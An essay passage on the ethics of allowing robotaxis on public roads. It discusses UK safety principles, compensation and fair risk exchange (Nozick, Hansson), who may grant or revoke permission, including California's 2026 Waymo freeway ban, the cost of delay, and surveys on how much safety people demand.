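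The department also mentions that one operator, Waymo, compares its software with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted. This is a much higher standard than the average driver, and probably higher than a careful one, since even good drivers make frequent small errors. But if the comparison uses emergencies in which human drivers crash, it shows how well the software gets out of dangerous situations that humans get into, and not whether it gets into new ones, such as entering a closed construction site, which an attentive driver would seldom do. Judging behaviour has a similar limitation, because a car can drive perfectly in every test and later misinterpret a rare scene.

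The government commissioned six public workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk, half with drivers and half with non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants found the "careful and competent" standard vague but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted information from manufacturers. When they discussed particular collisions, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. People who understand the standard this way may feel deceived the first time an approved car injures someone.

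The government has not yet settled the safety principles for automated vehicles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would receive the final version for approval in 2027. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the statement as a draft on 27 November 2026, two days after MPs debated driverless vehicles. Salisbury reports a trade body's complaint that the draft sets no requirements for the people who repair these vehicles and recalibrate their sensors. If a repairer recalibrates a sensor badly, anyone harmed as a result could easily mistake the repairer's fault for a system error.

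### Would compensation be enough?

A company's promise to fully compensate anyone it injures might not be enough to justify exposing people to risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks why people may not cross one another's boundaries if they pay compensation, for example after breaking someone's arm. Part of his answer is that if this were allowed, people would be afraid even if they knew they would be paid. A payment could cover the victim's fear as well as her injury, but people who lived in fear and never had an arm broken would get nothing.

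Nozick also objects to how this arrangement divides the benefits. Full compensation only returns the victim to where she was, so the person who injured her keeps everything he gained. If he had needed her permission, she could have asked for a share.

A woman who walks everywhere and never takes a robotaxi may still be frightened by the cars whenever she crosses a road. If none ever hits her, a promise of compensation is worth nothing to her. A single death can frighten many people. Shariff and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 per cent in October 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, a month after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

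However, fear is a poor guide to what a company should be allowed to do. It can fade with familiarity or grow with news coverage while the danger stays the same. If fear decided, a company could use advertising to gain the right to endanger people, and residents of nervous cities would have stronger rights than residents of calm ones. The woman may also have more reason to fear the human drivers whom the robotaxis replace.

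Nozick's point about sharing the benefits is harder to answer. The woman cannot bargain with the company, and Nozick is more willing to accept compensation afterwards when prior agreement would be impossible or very expensive, as it is with accidents. But a city could bargain for her. In return for the use of its streets, it might ask for lower speeds near schools or money for safer crossings. Otherwise the company pays at most for the damage it does, and it cannot compensate the woman if she dies.

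### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions. That right would forbid driving if it had no exceptions, so Hansson lets it give way when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. It isn't enough that other people gain more than the exposed person loses. Drivers meet the condition because they accept danger from one another's cars in exchange for being allowed to drive.

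A woman who never uses robotaxis may still benefit from them if they make the streets safer. Waymo's cars injure pedestrians far less often per mile than human drivers do. She benefits if each robotaxi trip replaces a trip in an ordinary car, but if people take robotaxis instead of buses, she faces more traffic and possibly more danger. Judging the effect on her therefore requires knowing how the passengers would otherwise have travelled, as well as the crash rate per mile.

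Even if driverless cars make a wheelchair user safer, the exchange may be unfair to her. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) warns that the vehicles on trial in the city are not wheelchair accessible, and that companies plan to run them without a driver who could help disabled passengers. She would encounter the cars when crossing the road but could not ride in one. If the software also recognised wheelchairs poorly, she would bear more of the risk than other people and get less of the benefit. Making the vehicles accessible would make the exchange fairer even if it prevented no crashes.

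The result of Hansson's test depends on how broadly one defines the "system". If it includes only robotaxis, the wheelchair user has a strong objection. If it includes all modern technology, the company could reply that she benefits from ambulances and antibiotics, and almost any risk would pass the test. The narrow definition is more convincing because a robotaxi company can change the terms of its own service and deserves no credit for antibiotics.

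*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) suggests a practical way to apply a similar test. In their view, a system is acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to its use, which requires a fair distribution of its benefits and remaining risks. To show this, a developer would prepare an *assurance case*, a written argument with supporting evidence. Britain has required safety cases of this kind for offshore oil platforms since the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. People affected by the system would help complete and check the argument, so the developer would have to state openly who bears the risk.

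*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes the kind of choice that such a document should reveal. In one patent, a driverless car in the middle lane has a lorry on its left and a small car on its right. It moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes than lorry drivers as a result, without having been asked. Goodall thinks the public might accept this if the company disclosed it and gave a good reason.

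### Who can give permission, and who can take it away?

Robotaxi passengers consent to some risk by booking a ride, but pedestrians have not consented to the risk from either robotaxis or human drivers. Requiring consent from every pedestrian would let any resident block everyone else's transport. The usual substitute is permission from a public body that is accountable to the people exposed, which works only if that body hears from them.

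In London, the national government allows companies to test driverless cars without consulting Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The government also issues permits for passenger services, but only with Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the city to issue these permits itself, as it does for taxis, and doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's streets. Local control would bring the decision closer to the people who face the risk, but it would also give more influence to other interests, such as those of private hire drivers, who told the committee they feared for their livelihoods. A city may properly consider the drivers' jobs, but if it kept out a much safer service to protect them, some pedestrians would be injured who would otherwise have been unharmed.

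Consultations can also miss the people with the most at stake. The government's summary of an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 80 responses, including nine from insurers, seven from developers or manufacturers and eleven from safety and road-user groups, but none from a disability group. Some respondents asked for more democratic scrutiny, and others objected that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' own safety arguments.

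Whoever gives permission must also be able to withdraw it, because nobody can know beforehand exactly how safe a fleet will be. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a safety advantage on the road takes billions of miles, and more if the advantage is small. Even Waymo has not driven far enough to measure its death rate. The first approval is therefore partly a bet, and people can more reasonably accept it if someone can revoke it.

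California's Department of Motor Vehicles used that power on 11 November 2026, when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that officials found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into places where people were working, despite restrictions and corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that its cars hit nothing. Waymo nevertheless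 paused freeway driving in its other markets.

The ban is hard to justify by the standard of positive risk balance, since Waymo's overall record is excellent. It makes more sense as protection for road workers, an identifiable group whose risk the software had probably raised. It was also narrow, leaving Waymo's service on city streets alone. Waymo could not defend itself with its published crash comparison, which leaves out freeways. Without that freeway data, nobody knows how much harm the ban will cause. Some passengers will travel by human-driven car instead, and if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall, some of those passengers or the people around them may be hurt.

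The episode also shows why companies should have to disclose more than crashes. Cars that enter a construction site without hitting anyone do not appear in injury statistics. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that a video of the car at the police traffic break had gone viral. But a regulator can't rely on bystanders to film every mistake. Some respondents to the British call for evidence wanted mandatory reporting of near misses. Several wanted it for all incidents, often because they thought the software might fail to record minor ones or companies might conceal them. Regulators should also disclose what they know promptly. The California department announced its ban six days after it took effect, although road workers had an interest in knowing about the hazard sooner.

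### The case against waiting

Safeguards take time to develop, and people die on the roads in the meantime. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average driver. Over 30 years, allowing them at 10 per cent would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, because the benefits would begin earlier and experience on real roads would help developers improve the software faster.

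Deaths caused by delaying robotaxis are easy to overlook because no robotaxi company is involved in them. But a cyclist killed by a drunk driver during a five-year delay was just as careful as a robotaxi's victim, and she did not consent to her risk either. A regulator decides who will be in danger whether it grants or refuses permission.

This is a strong argument against demanding perfection. It is weaker when the software is only 10 per cent safer than the average driver, because careful people could then be worse off. The RAND totals do not show how the benefits are distributed. But if the software is as safe as Waymo's appears to be, careful people probably lose from delay too.

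*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* goes further and argues that governments should eventually ban the sale of new human-driven cars for public roads, once driverless cars are as easy to get, cost about the same, meet people's needs equally well and endanger others less. Driving oneself would then resemble driving drunk, because it would expose other people to danger that the driver could easily avoid.

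The article compares such a ban with compulsory vaccination. People who refuse a vaccine can infect others, and everybody is better protected when more people are vaccinated. Driverless cars may work similarly, because they can coordinate with one another. The article cites estimates that they would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. Each additional percentage point would therefore save about 110 lives a year up to 10 per cent, and about 300 between 50 and 90 per cent.

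The article argues that a ban on ordinary cars is easier to justify than compulsory vaccination. A vaccine has small risks of its own, different from those of the disease, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk that travellers already face. The ban also doesn't require anyone to accept an injection. It would come gradually, and governments could begin with tax credits, higher taxes on ordinary cars or buyback schemes. People could still drive for pleasure on private tracks.

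The claim that travellers would face only a smaller version of the same risk is doubtful. A careful driver who switches trades a risk she partly controls for one she cannot, and if the software is only slightly safer than the average driver, her new risk may be larger. According to the article, she need not switch if riding would be more dangerous for her than driving. She may also endanger others less than the software does, in which case the comparison with drunk driving fails. A fair ban would therefore require software that is safer than careful drivers, not just average ones. A ban would also strengthen the case for compensation, because nobody could tell an injured passenger that she had chosen the risk.

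### Are demands for extreme safety a bias?

Many people want far more than a positive risk balance. Shariff and colleagues questioned 4,566 people in three studies, and in one of these only 11 per cent said they would ride in a driverless car 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The researchers blame two biases. People overrate their own driving, and they show *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person.

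The third study, with 1,925 participants, tested whether people would demand less safety if they had a more realistic view of their own abilities. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their abilities, including their driving. On average, these participants ranked themselves as safer than 61 per cent of drivers, compared with 73 per cent in the other group. They also demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but not detectably less from a driverless car. Across both groups, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Overrating their own driving is therefore probably not the main reason people demand so much safety from driverless cars.

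Wanting a car safer than 79 per cent of drivers is also less extreme than it sounds, because a typical driver is much safer than the average if a reckless minority causes many of the crashes, as in the invented region. Someone who wants software to drive rather better than a typical driver is asking for something close to Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely safe driver would gain no safety from a car only 10 per cent safer than average.

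Demanding more safety from software than from a human taxi driver is harder to justify, since in both cases participants were choosing how safe the ride must be. The higher demand may be simple prejudice, but participants may also have doubted that anyone could measure the software's safety so precisely, or worried that thousands of cars could fail together. The study cannot separate these explanations.

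Shariff and colleagues also describe a preference that looks more like a mistake. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Psychologists call this *betrayal aversion*, because people react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them. Unless the harm from the vaccine was far worse than the disease, the participants chose the more dangerous option. Someone who rejects a much safer car because its rare errors feel like a betrayal makes the same choice, and other people on the road share the consequences.

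DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a more recent British survey, which also found that people demand a high level of safety. Only 3.7 per cent of respondents said they would use a driverless car that was slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver, 36.8 per cent would use one that was equally safe, and 56.5 per cent would use one that was slightly safer. The share reached three quarters only when the car was much safer. The low figure for an equally safe car need not reflect bias, since a careful driver would be no safer by switching to it.

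All these surveys measure whether people would ride in a driverless car, not whether they would let others do so. Anyone may decline a ride for any reason, including a mistaken one, but keeping the cars off the road requires a reason that other people can accept. The woman who walks everywhere can fairly insist that robotaxis not make her less safe, that someone independent check this, and that the company pay if one injures her. It would be unfair to insist that they be nearly perfect, because human drivers would go on killing people as careful as she is while she waited.
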